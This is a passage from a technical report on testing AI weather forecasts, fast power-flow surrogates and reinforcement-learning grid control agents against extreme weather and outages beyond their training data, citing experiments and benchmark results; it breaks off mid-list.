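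Power stations also age. According to Utility Dive, NERC's yearly measure of the share of conventional generation that is unexpectedly unavailable reached 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% before. Coal plants and efficient gas plants accounted for most of the increase. Records from past winters may therefore understate ordinary breakdowns, as well as overstate failures from freezing. Discarding old data would remove some outdated patterns, but it would also remove many of the rare extreme events that a model can learn from.

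An assessor can list an AI system's inputs, output and built-in limits, then look for the four kinds of change under each hazard. For a surrogate that screens line failures in an ice storm, the unfamiliar inputs might be heavy flows between regions, the bad measurements might be stuck SCADA values from damaged substations, and the change to the grid is the loss of the lines already down. If the surrogate doesn't receive the list of open switches, those lost lines also change the relation it learned between inputs and output.

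| Hazard | Altered data | Altered grid condition | Affected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Temperatures and cooling demand beyond past values; metered demand lowered by agreed cutbacks | Lower line limits; weaker gas turbines; faster ageing of transformers | Demand forecasts; surrogates with fixed ratings; control agents |
| Cold | Long cold spells without precedent; steeper heating demand; closures; records that omit unserved demand | Frozen plants; gas shortages; higher line limits | Demand and plant-failure forecasts; reserve planning |
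| Ice | Wrong wind readings; lost or stale SCADA values; demand missing from homes without power | Iced turbine blades; broken lines; fallen trees | Wind forecasts; state estimation; alarm assistants |
| High wind | Few past examples of turbine shutdown; extra heating demand | Sudden loss of wind power; several lines out together; better cooling of the remaining lines | Wind and demand forecasts; surrogates; topology control |
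| Wildfire and smoke | Dimmed sunlight; conflicting satellite values | Faults on dirty insulators; more sensitive protection settings | Solar forecasts; outage prediction; control agents |
| Flood | Loss of all readings from one site | Whole substations out of service | State estimation; surrogates; topology control |
| Drought | Reservoir levels and water temperatures beyond past values | Less hydropower; plants limited by cooling water | Hydropower forecasts; reserve planning |
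| Solar storm | Wrong time stamps and phase angles; few large storms in the records | Saturated transformers; greater need for reactive power; unstable voltage | Forecasts of ground currents; state estimation; voltage control |

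## Testing forecasts against extremes they have not seen

Once assessors know which inputs a storm can disturb, they need to test the forecast on weather more extreme than its training data to measure how many megawatts its error could be. The test has to cover two models, because most grid forecasts take two steps. A weather model predicts temperature, wind and cloud, and then a second model, often the grid operator's own, converts that prediction into megawatts of demand, wind power or solar power.

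### From the weather to megawatts

Physics-based weather models forecast the weather from equations for the movement and heat of the air. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over six or twelve hours, then predict one such change at a time until they reach the day in question. Once trained, they run in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

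Let w be the weather that arrives, ŵ the forecast of it, f the demand model and y the actual demand. The error of the final forecast then has two parts:

f(ŵ) − y = [f(ŵ) − f(w)] + [f(w) − y]

The first bracket is the weather model's error after it passes through the demand model. The second is the demand model's own error, which would remain if the weather forecast were perfect. An analyst can separate them after a storm by running the demand model twice, once with the forecast weather and once with the measured weather.

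The effect of a weather forecast error depends on how strongly demand or generation responds to the weather. If demand rises by 400 megawatts per degree of cold, a forecast that is three degrees too warm underestimates demand by 1,200 megawatts. At moderate wind speeds, a turbine's output grows roughly with the cube of the speed, so a wind forecast 10% too low makes the power forecast 27% too low. Solar output is nearly proportional to sunlight, so if misjudged cloud or smoke makes the sunlight forecast 10% too low, the power forecast is also about 10% too low.

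Operators plan for net load, and the net load forecast combines all of these errors. Suppose the demand forecast has a typical error of 1,200 megawatts and the wind forecast has one of 900. If the errors are independent, the typical error in net load is √(1,200² + 900²), or 1,500 megawatts. If one misjudged cold front causes both errors, so that demand is higher than forecast whenever wind is lower, the errors add up to 2,100 megawatts.

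### Why a good average can hide a bad night

A year has 8,760 hours, of which perhaps twenty are dangerous. Suppose demand model A is wrong by 500 megawatts in every ordinary hour and by 3,200 in the twenty worst, while model B is wrong by 520 megawatts in every hour of the year. Model A has the lower average error, at 506 megawatts, but an operator would want model B in a cold snap.

Many evaluations use the root mean square error, which squares each error before averaging and takes the root at the end:

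RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (forecast − actual)² )

Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, but in this example it only makes the models' scores nearly equal, at 522 megawatts for A and 520 for B. Neither score shows whether A's worst forecasts were too high or too low.

### A decision tree on a very cold night

Suppose demand rises by 400 megawatts for each degree the temperature falls. The coldest hour in the training data was −8 °C, and tonight the temperature falls to −16 °C. A decision tree sorts the training hours into groups with rules such as "colder than −7 °C", and its forecast for a new hour is the average demand of the group that hour belongs to. All hours colder than the lowest dividing line belong to the same group, so the tree's forecast is the same at −16 °C as at −8 °C. Tonight's forecast is therefore 8 × 400 = 3,200 megawatts too low.

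That figure assumes that the coldest group contains only hours at −8 °C. If the hours in it average −7 °C, the shortfall rises to 3,600. Averaging hundreds of trees, as a random forest does, doesn't fix the problem, because every tree's prediction is flat in that region. This may be one reason ERCOT adds a neural network to its mostly tree-based tools in some extreme weather.

A linear model fits a straight line to the training hours and extends it to colder temperatures. If demand keeps rising by 400 megawatts per degree, the line is exactly right at −16 °C. The forecast will be wrong if the slope changes beyond the training data. For example, backup heaters might switch on below −10 °C and raise the slope to 600 megawatts per degree, or every heater might already be running at full power at −12 °C, so that demand stops rising.

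| Demand below −8 °C | True rise by −16 °C | Error of the tree | Error of the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 400 MW per degree throughout | 3,200 MW | 3,200 MW too low | None |
| Rises by 600 MW per degree below −10 °C | 4,400 MW | 4,400 MW too low | 1,200 MW too low |
| Stops rising at −12 °C | 1,600 MW | 1,600 MW too low | 1,600 MW too high |

The tree errs on the dangerous side in all three cases. The linear model can err either way, and an assessor can't tell which from the training data alone. A neural network's forecasts may level off, continue the trend or do something else, depending on its design and training.

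Suppose the weather forecast is also wrong and predicts −12 °C. If demand follows the straight line, the linear model's forecast is 1,600 megawatts too low, entirely because of the weather forecast. The tree's forecast is still 3,200 megawatts too low, as before. A utility using the tree would gain nothing that night from buying a perfect weather forecast, so it is useful to calculate the two brackets separately.

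### A weather model that never saw a major hurricane

AI weather models might flatten out in the same way. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), the preprint of Sun et al.'s 2025 PNAS article, tests this directly. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it doesn't appear in the training data. Because real gray swans are too rare to study easily, the researchers created some by removing storms from the training data.

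The team trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on five versions of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, for the years 1979 to 2015. The first version was the full data set. The second left out every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. The third and fourth left out such samples only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific. The fifth left out as many samples as the second, but at random and without removing any strong cyclone, because a model might do worse simply from having less training data. The team trained FourCastNet five times on each version, from different random starting points.

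The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Models trained on the full data or on the randomly thinned data predicted this intensification about a day late, but nearly all of their 255 forecasts brought the pressure below 970 hectopascals, the Category 5 level. Models trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted that Lee would first weaken. Their five-day forecasts stayed above 980 hectopascals, which is close to the lowest tropical pressure in their training data. When started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in that data, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the range they were trained on.

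All of these models scored about equally well on ordinary global weather and on weak cyclones, so an evaluation based on those scores would not have revealed any problem.

Models trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin did much better on storms in that basin. They predicted that every test storm would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the model trained without strong local cyclones did about as well as the one trained on the full data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help in this way, although their central pressure can be just as low. Sun and colleagues attribute this to physical differences, since tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that condensing water releases and storms further from the equator do not. If the same holds for temperature, a model that has learned from similar freezes elsewhere might be able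 to predict a record freeze in Texas. A utility's demand model is less likely to benefit, because it is usually trained only on data from the utility's own customers.

The experiment covers one fairly old model and one type of storm. The researchers chose FourCastNet partly because it took the least computation to train, and they expect the result to apply to other models but did not test any. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a contrasting result from tests of StormGen, a model that generates artificial storms, on severe storms withheld from its training. StormGen produced 32 versions of each withheld storm from the storm's first rainfall and a label marking it as extreme. These versions extended beyond the limits of the training data towards the longest and most intense of the withheld storms. However, generating a plausible extreme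 storm is easier than predicting when one will occur, and the label already indicated that the storm was severe. The two results are compatible if a model can represent extremes that it would not forecast without such a label.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Whereas the cyclone experiment altered the training data, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, Science Advances, 2026) tested existing models on real weather outside the range of their training data. For every point on a global grid and every calendar month, the researchers took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the models' training years. Any value beyond these in the test year counted as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

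The comparison was between three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) and HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first days of the forecast, when operators decide which plants to start. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

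The AI models' forecasts were also too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. The error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather exceeded the old record, which Zhang and colleagues compare to a soft cap on the predictions. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records of any size and tended to underestimate extreme heat and wind only slightly. On a grid, both temperature errors tend to make demand forecasts too low. A wind forecast that is too weak understates generation in moderate wind, but in a gale it may overstate generation by missing a turbine shutdown.

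The AI models tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. An operator who averages forecasts from three AI suppliers may therefore gain less protection than if the models' errors were independent.

Applying these counts to a grid requires care. Because the records are monthly and local, an unusually mild day in January can count as a heat record even though it lowers demand for heating. One heatwave can produce thousands of records at neighbouring points, so the number of independent events is far smaller than 162,751. The wind values are for a height of 10 metres, well below the hub of a modern turbine.

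AI weather models may underestimate extreme cold more than extreme heat. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measures how strongly they pull extremes back towards ordinary values. In forecasts five days ahead, this damping coefficient was between about 0.34 and 0.56 for cold events, including the Texas freeze of 2021, and no more than about 0.28 for heat. If a night were eight degrees colder than any in the training data and the forecast lost 40% of that excess, it would be 3.2 degrees too warm. If each degree of cold added 400 megawatts of demand, the demand forecast would then be almost 1,300 megawatts too low.

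Yet case studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in a May 2026 presentation found that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that summer's Pacific Northwest heatwave. Both findings can be true, because a model can predict that a severe freeze is coming, and where, without correctly predicting its lowest temperature, which a demand forecast needs.

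### Storm tracks, ensembles and a dispute about scoring

Even critics of AI weather models accept that they forecast routine weather well, and the models also do well on some extremes. According to the same presentation, they predict the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately than HRES does. However, a 2025 evaluation by DeMaria and colleagues found that their errors in predicting intensity were larger than those of the physics-based forecasts that weather services use. A record storm's intensity is rare by definition, but its track depends mostly on ordinary large-scale winds. Utilities can use the track to decide where to send repair crews, but intensity is a better guide to how many poles will fall. Zhang and colleagues also note that GraphCast predicted the extreme rain in Dubai in 2024 well, although it was unprecedented there.

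A more serious objection is that the Science Advances comparison was unfair. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that GraphCast and similar models learn by minimising squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of all the possible outcomes. Suppose a city will reach either 34 °C or 40 °C tomorrow, with equal probability, and its record is 39 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 37 °C, which is below the record even though the record has an even chance of being broken. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it will forecast a temperature near 34 °C or near 40 °C, and will sometimes predict a new record.

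To make the comparison fair, Wessel and colleagues used *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. On 19 July, a day of extreme heat in London, every forecast in the physics ensemble from 84 hours earlier was too cool. Over the whole year, 39–45% of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

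The AI ensembles also gave more reliable probabilities. Three days ahead, records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics ensemble predicted, but 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

A standard statistical correction closes much of the gap. With it, the physics ensemble missed only 9–16% of records entirely, about as few as the AI ensembles. The corrected version then predicted records too often, and it still scored worse overall than the AI models on extremes. But many weather services make some such correction before anyone uses their forecasts, so an AI supplier who claims an advantage over the raw physics forecast is using a weak baseline.

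This result may not apply directly to the grid because it covers only heat, and the worst recent winter emergencies came from cold. Its records are also based on 1979 to 2017, so a model trained on later years may already have seen hotter days and could forecast a "record" without extrapolating. Still, it is strong evidence that the failure in the Science Advances study isn't inherent to AI weather models. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2026) quotes Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of that study, as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events, but that claim now looks too strong for heat.

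The comparison is unfair, but its result still matters to a utility that feeds a single AI forecast into its demand model. A forecast of 37 °C may be a good average, but the utility will still prepare the grid for a 37 °C day.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang (who also led the Science Advances study) and colleagues (2026) compared three single-forecast AI models with HRES on the records of 2022. They found that the ranking depended on the score. HRES tended to do better when they counted only the cases in which a record had occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models' errors on extremes were mostly misses, whereas HRES's were mostly false alarms.

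Testing forecasts only on observed records can create a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. Someone who predicts a record every day will look excellent on the days when one occurs. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem and also selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES performed better on those cases too.

Scores that include false alarms bring their own bias. One of those that Biegert and colleagues used for heat, for a forecast x, an outcome y and a threshold t, is

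s(x, y) = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

where the small plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Take a miss, with the forecast one degree below the threshold and the outcome one degree above. The score is 1. Now swap them, so that the forecast is a degree above and the outcome a degree below. The score is 0 − 1 + 4 = 3, and higher is worse. A false alarm therefore costs three times as much as an equally large miss. A grid operator would usually want the opposite weighting, because an unnecessary reserve costs money while a missed peak can end in load shedding.

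### Forecasts of solar storms

Forecasters have less time and far fewer examples to work with for solar storms. Rohan Kannan, an intern at Microsoft Research, presented the company's model, which gives 30 to 60 minutes' warning, on 30 September 2026. According to PSM7's *Сонячні бурі загрожують енергомережам*, a Ukrainian news report on the work, the model combines solar wind measurements and forecasts of two indices of magnetic activity with latitude, geology and how well the ground conducts electricity. It then calculates a risk for each of 66,935 substations in the continental United States.

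On historical data, the system caught 76.5% of significant events and 81.2% of strong ones, but only 64.1% of extreme ones, which matter most. The lower rate for extreme events may reflect the same weakness as in the weather models, or it may only reflect how few extreme storms there are in the data.

PSM7 reports no false-alarm rate, and without one the detection rates are of little use in deciding how an operator should react to a warning. Suppose that one in 1,000 forecasts for a substation precedes an extreme event, and that the system also gives a false warning in 2% of the remaining cases. In 100,000 forecasts there would be 64 correct warnings and 1,998 false ones, so about 3% of warnings would be right. The event rate and false-alarm rate in this example are invented, but when events are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than correct ones. According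 to PSM7, Microsoft says the system needs further validation with power companies and their operating data, and it is not yet in operational use.

The developers of DAGGER, a model described by NASA that forecasts 30 minutes ahead, compared its predictions with measurements from the geomagnetic storms of August 2011 and March 2015. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) goes further and withholds an entire storm, the great one of May 2024. The models tested had to predict the disturbance of the ground's magnetic field half an hour ahead at 619 moments of that storm. One was a specialised neural network that had trained only on storms from 2010 to 2015, and the researchers did not update it during the 2024 storm. For each forecast, they gave the same five past examples to their general-purpose model and to a simple method that averages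 similar cases, so any advantage over that method had to come from the model and not from better information. *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* reports that some neural networks beat simple baselines, including the assumption that the present value will persist, on the largest disturbances.

### How to run the test

Much less evidence of this kind exists for the second step, predicting megawatts from weather. The peak-hour errors that FERC reported for southeastern forecasters allow a comparison between two storms, but not between either storm and an ordinary week. None of the weather comparisons above evaluated forecasts of sunlight, so they don't provide this evidence for solar power. A utility will often have to produce the figures itself, which is practical for demand because a demand model is small enough to retrain many times.

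The test should withhold whole events from the training data. Utilities often set aside a random fifth of all hours instead, which makes forecasts of extremes look much more accurate than they are. In a 72-hour cold spell, about 14 hours would go into the test and 58 into the training data. For 96% of the test hours, the hour before or after would be in the training data, with nearly the same temperature and demand. The tree from the earlier example would have trained on hours close to −16 °C and would look accurate. The test would reveal its error of 3,200 megawatts if the utility removed the entire cold spell from the training data, along with a few days on either side. The extra days matter because many models use the previous day's demand as an input.

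Removing one storm at a time from the training data shows how the model would perform in another storm like those it has seen. To learn how it would perform in a worse one, the utility has to remove every event beyond a chosen severity, as Sun and colleagues did, and compare the resulting model with one trained after removing the same amount of ordinary data instead. It should fix the severity limit and the list of events before seeing any results, so that it isn't tempted to exclude a storm that the model forecast badly.

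Weather inputs can leak information about an event withheld from training. Suppose a utility removes Winter Storm Elliott (December 2022) from its demand model's training data, then tests the model on that storm using new forecasts from an AI weather model trained on data from 2022. Because the weather model was trained on the storm, the demand forecast will look more accurate than it would have been at the time. The utility can avoid this problem by using weather forecasts archived at the time, or by testing on storms that occurred after the weather model's training data ends.

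Utilities can rarely retrain the weather model themselves. Retraining is expensive, and Physics World reports Zhang as saying that some of the newest models belong to large technology companies and are not public. Developers could agree on a list of landmark events, such as Winter Storm Uri and the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, and train one version of each model without them. Buyers could then compare models on the same unseen weather. Developers would still train the version for daily use on all the data, so the test would measure how well the method extrapolates, not how well the exact model in the control room does.

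The utility should report errors in the withheld events separately from those in ordinary hours, and under-forecasts separately from over-forecasts. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, it can choose which hours to score using information known in advance, such as a forecast temperature below −10 °C, regardless of what demand turned out to be. It can also weight errors by their cost. If each megawatt of under-forecast costs nine times as much as a megawatt of over-forecast, the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the level that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. A model that predicts average demand instead will be too low about half the time, even if it predicts the average perfectly.

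The result means little without a comparison. A simple baseline might be a straight line through temperature and demand, or the demand on the most similar past day. A physics-based baseline for demand could calculate the heat that buildings lose, and for the weather it should be the physics ensemble after statistical correction. One common way to express the comparison is

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline)

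Suppose a learned model is off by 400 megawatts in ordinary hours, while the straight line is off by 600. In the withheld storms, the learned model is off by 1,500 megawatts and the straight line by 1,200. The learned model's skill relative to the straight line is therefore 33% in ordinary hours and −25% in the storms. The utility might reasonably use the learned model all year but still want the straight line on the coldest nights.

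Even when a model passes every test, the result rests on few events. Three storms of 72 hours each provide 216 hours of test data, but the hours within one storm share the same weather and largely the same errors, so they count as only three trials. If a model stays within its error limit in all three, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is still 63% per storm. After ten successes in ten storms, the bound is 26%.

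## Testing fast grid models and control agents

Surrogate models and control agents are harder to check than demand forecasts. A utility can compare a forecast with the next day's meter readings, but most of the failures that matter for surrogates and agents have never happened on its own grid. Researchers therefore disconnect a line, raise demand or corrupt a measurement in a computer model of the grid, then compare the AI system's output with a full physical calculation. How much they can learn about performance in a storm depends on which of these conditions they change and whether they change them together.

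### Surrogates after the loss of a line

Suppose three identical lines bring 900 megawatts to a city. Each carries 300 and has a limit of 400. If a storm brings down one line, the other two carry 450 each and are overloaded, although demand and generation haven't changed. A surrogate that takes only demand and generation as inputs will still estimate 300 megawatts per line and classify the case as safe.

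Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, measured how much accuracy learned power-flow models lose when a line is disconnected. They used two standard test networks with 14 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators or customers connect. They calculated the true flows with the Newton–Raphson method, which repeatedly corrects a first guess until the power entering each bus matches the power leaving it. They tested models trained only on the intact grid, using 2,000 intact cases and 2,000 cases with one randomly chosen line disconnected.

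On the 14-bus grid, the best model's mean squared error rose about 29-fold after an outage, from 0.051 to 1.467. On the 118-bus grid, the most accurate model before the outage was a small network called ResNet, whose error rose 70-fold, from 0.113 to 7.897. The error of a medium-sized version of another model, PowerFlowNet, rose from 0.184 to 4.184. Choosing the most accurate model on the intact grid would therefore have led to almost twice the error after an outage. Because these errors are squared, a 70-fold increase means the typical error grew about eightfold.

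PowerFlowNet receives the list of connected lines as an input, so missing information doesn't fully explain its errors. It had learned how power flows through one network, and the outage changed that network.

Including outages in the training data greatly reduced the large PowerFlowNet's error after an outage. On the 14-bus grid, the error fell from 1.467 to 0.141 when 1% of the training cases had a line out, and to 0.078 when 10% did. But that grid has only 20 lines. If the training set again held 10,000 cases, 1% would be 100 outages, or about five per line, so the model had probably trained on the loss of nearly every line in the test. If a storm takes out three or four lines of a large grid, that combination is unlikely to be in any training set.

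### The seconds after a fault

Power-flow models estimate where the grid settles after a disturbance. Time-domain simulations follow the generators and voltages through the first seconds, which shows whether the grid settles at all. *Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time domain simulation* (Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer, 2025) reports tests at Delft University of Technology of a machine learning model that does this simulation for a 9-bus grid with three generators. The model takes the state of the grid just after a disturbance and predicts the next two seconds.

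In one experiment, the model trained on changes in generator output of up to 50% in either direction and was tested on cuts of 50% to 70%. The worst error in voltage angle rose from 0.03 to 0.15, but the predicted curves still followed the true ones fairly well. In another, the model trained on cases with one of four lines out and was tested on the loss of one of two other lines. The worst angle error rose from 0.01 to 4.22. The worst voltage error rose from 0.01% to 8% of the normal value, while operators commonly try to keep voltage within about 5% of normal.

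Unlike a larger cut in generation, which only changes the numbers in the grid's equations, a lost line changes the equations themselves. The model also had only four outages to learn from, which isn't much to generalise from. All the simulated grids remained stable, so the study doesn't show whether the model would predict a collapse.

Further training on 100 examples of the new outages took 46 seconds, including the time to simulate them, and cut the error in frequency by about a factor of 100. Arowolo and colleagues still consider this impractical, because someone has to know which outages to simulate. In a storm, operators usually know which lines are already down and could retrain the model for that damage, but they don't know which line will fail next.

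The model ran about 300 times faster than the conventional solver, which needed 0.2 seconds per case. Preparing it took 4,365 seconds, the time the solver needs for about 22,000 cases, so a utility with fewer cases than that would save no time. (The paper's own break-even figure, 6.9 million, divides the preparation time by the model's running time instead of by the time saved.)

### What later surrogates achieve

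Both of these earlier results come from small grids, and researchers have since trained models on far more varied data. *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) contains 859,800 solved cases on six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses. The cases include up to two outages, and some are so close to the grid's limit that slightly more load would leave the equations without a solution. The team used the data to test three graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring buses along the lines.

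Models trained only on the intact grid again did poorly when one or two components were out. Training on single outages improved the results for both single and double outages, which suggests that a utility doesn't need to simulate every pair of outages. The models still did poorly near the grid's limit unless the training data included similar cases. Training only on such cases improved their results near the limit but made them worse in ordinary conditions.

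None of the models came close to the precision of Newton–Raphson, and the fastest was about five times quicker, far short of the thousandfold speed-up that Hamann claims for his team's models. But when Rivera and colleagues started Newton–Raphson from a standard first guess, it found a solution in only 66% of cases on the 118-bus grid and 43% on the 500-bus grid. Operators normally start from the last known state, which is a better guess, though less so when a storm has just changed the network.

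Some recent models do better with outages:

- *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) reports that with two lines out, the average voltage error on a 14-bus grid only rose from 0.033% to 0.072% of the normal value.
- Arowolo and Cremer's next model estimates the cheapest safe generator settings. According to *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), it trained only on intact grids, yet its cost stayed within 3% of the best possible with one component out. It did worst on a 118-bus data set whose flows differed most from those in training.
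- *Loop-OPF* (2026) tested its model on 14 line and generator outages that were absent from training. The worst overload averaged at most 1.6%, while two competing models that also received the new network layout reached 2.5% to 17.6% on the three congested grids.

Average voltage error is a poor measure of the error at the weakest bus, and a model with a small cost error can still produce dangerous settings. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) tested GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM, three large models trained on many networks so that users can apply them to a new one with little or no further training. After the researchers added a short line to a 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM's cost error stayed at 1.1%, but its settings pushed nearby generators past their reactive-power limits by 482% of their range, compared with 23% before.

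The baseline in these tests was the usual simplified power flow equation, based on phase angles. It is fast and needs no training, so a learned model that does worse has no obvious use.

| Condition | GENCO, after further training on the test grid | LUMINA | GridSFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines removed | Error up to 5.5 times higher; still better than the baseline | Error up to 3.5 times higher | Reactive-power violation below 10% |
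| Line added | Error up to 20 times higher; still better than the baseline | Error as large as the baseline's | Violation up to 482% |
| Load at the grid's limit | Voltage error 100 to 1,000 times higher | Error 16 times the baseline's | Still better than the baseline |

Storms mainly remove lines, which these models handle better than additions, but emergency switching can add a connection by closing a switch that normally stays open. High load is the more common danger. In the training data for the 2,000-bus grid, LUMINA's loads reached only 1% above the normal level, while GridSFM's reached 20% above it. Jolotia and Pareek give this difference as the reason GridSFM's errors grew more slowly.

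Nothing in the models' output showed that they had failed. GridSFM still produced generator settings when the load was too high for any solution to exist. LUMINA doesn't receive the lines' electrical properties or ratings as input, so its output didn't change when the researchers made a group of lines six times longer, and it became less accurate than the baseline. The same would happen if a heatwave lowered the lines' ratings.

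The same two researchers also propose a repair. Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, train a surrogate to predict a rescaled solution

z = Σ^(−1/2) (y − μ)

where y contains the voltages and power outputs, μ is their average and Σ describes how they vary together. After an outage, engineers solve a few hundred cases on the changed grid, calculate a new μ and Σ, and use them to convert the surrogate's output back into physical values. On grids of 30 to 300 buses with one or two lines out, this reduced errors by a factor of 6 to 28.

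The method helps when operators want to examine thousands of demand and wind scenarios on one damaged grid. It doesn't help with an ordinary N-1 check, in which each lost component creates a different network. If each of 10,000 networks needed 300 solved cases, preparing the surrogate would take three million calculations, compared with 10,000 to run the check without it.

Most of these results also come from grids much smaller than a real one. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) describes size as an open problem, since models trained on small networks perform worse on larger ones. A buyer should therefore ask for a test on the utility's own network, and for the number of dangerous failures the model misses as well as its average error. If 50 of 10,000 possible failures are dangerous, and a surrogate classifies five of those 50 as safe and the rest correctly,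 it is right in 99.95% of cases but misses a tenth of the dangerous ones.

### How a control agent learns

Unlike a surrogate, which estimates the effect of a given situation, a control agent chooses how to respond to it. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys agents for topology control, which usually make one decision every five minutes of simulated time.

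The *observation* is the data the agent receives at each step, such as generation, demand, line flows and the position of switches. The *action* is its choice, which may be to do nothing. The *reward* is a number that the simulator returns after each action, and an *episode* is one continuous run, which ends when the period is over or the grid fails. The agent learns to increase the expected value of

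r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward one day ahead, or 288 steps, counts for only about 6% of an immediate one. An agent with that setting has little reason to prepare today for tomorrow's storm.

In topology control, the agent can either disconnect or reconnect a line, or split a substation by moving some of its lines, generators and customers to a second busbar (a metal conductor that connects them). Splitting costs almost nothing and can divert power from an overloaded line, but the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of connected elements. A substation with four lines, two generators and one group of customers has 55 usable arrangements, and a large substation can have more than 65,000.

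### Grid2Op, the competitions and RL2Grid

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the operator of France's high-voltage grid. Grid2Op calculates the power flows after every action and limits, for example, how fast generators can change their output and how soon an agent can reconnect a line. If a line remains overloaded for more than a few steps, the simulator disconnects it. In 2019 RTE launched a series of competitions on this problem, called Learning to Run a Power Network, which continued until 2023.

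Competitors chose their own inputs and short lists of actions, which made their methods hard to compare. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark of 39 standard tasks built on Grid2Op. Staff from RTE and two other grid operators helped develop it. Each episode lasts a month, and the reward combines survival, spare capacity on the lines and the cost of changing generation. Some tasks include an "opponent" that disconnects a random line without warning, as bad weather might.

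The main score is the survival rate, the share of the month that passes before the grid fails. The table gives the best result among three widely used learning algorithms on the easiest topology tasks. In the last column, the agents also used a simple rule. One such rule prevents any action while every line is below 95% of its limit. Another does the same and also restores the original layout once the danger has passed.

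| Grid and events | Best agent without a rule | Best agent with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 buses, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 buses, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

On the 14-bus grid, the best agent kept power flowing for almost the whole month. On the larger grids, no agent lasted nine days on average. These numbers don't isolate the effect of outages. On the 118-bus grid, agents that used a rule survived longer in the task with random outages than in the one without, perhaps because the task with outages also included batteries. Grid size seems to be at least as difficult for agents as the outages.

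The scores also understate what is possible, because Marchesini and colleagues tested basic algorithms and limited each run to 48 hours of computing. But the scores are averages from the end of training, so they don't show how an agent would cope with conditions absent from its training. The demand and generation data are synthetic, and the opponent takes out one random line at a time, whereas a storm can take out several neighbouring lines at once.

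The 95% rule can fail in hot weather. If heat lowers a line's true limit to 16% below the value in the software, 95% of the software's limit is 113% of the true one. The rule would then keep the agent idle while the line was already overloaded.

### Wrong readings in a 14-bus grid

An agent can also fail because its measurements are wrong, even when the grid is undamaged. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested this, partly because the EU's AI Act requires robustness but doesn't give a detailed method for measuring it. They ran an existing topology agent on the 14-bus grid in Grid2Op and averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

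At each step, a new fault began with a fixed probability, which the researchers set at values from 20% to 100%. Each fault affected one randomly chosen reading of generation, demand or line flow. A fifth of faults set the reading to zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random factor. Faults lasted six steps, or half an hour, on average, so about 1.2 were active at a time at the lowest probability and about six at the highest. They changed only the readings the agent received, so they could damage the grid only through the agent's actions.

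The researchers compared each run with one in which the agent had correct readings. Four of their measures are the most useful here:

- *Reward lost* is the total reward with correct readings minus the total reward with faults.
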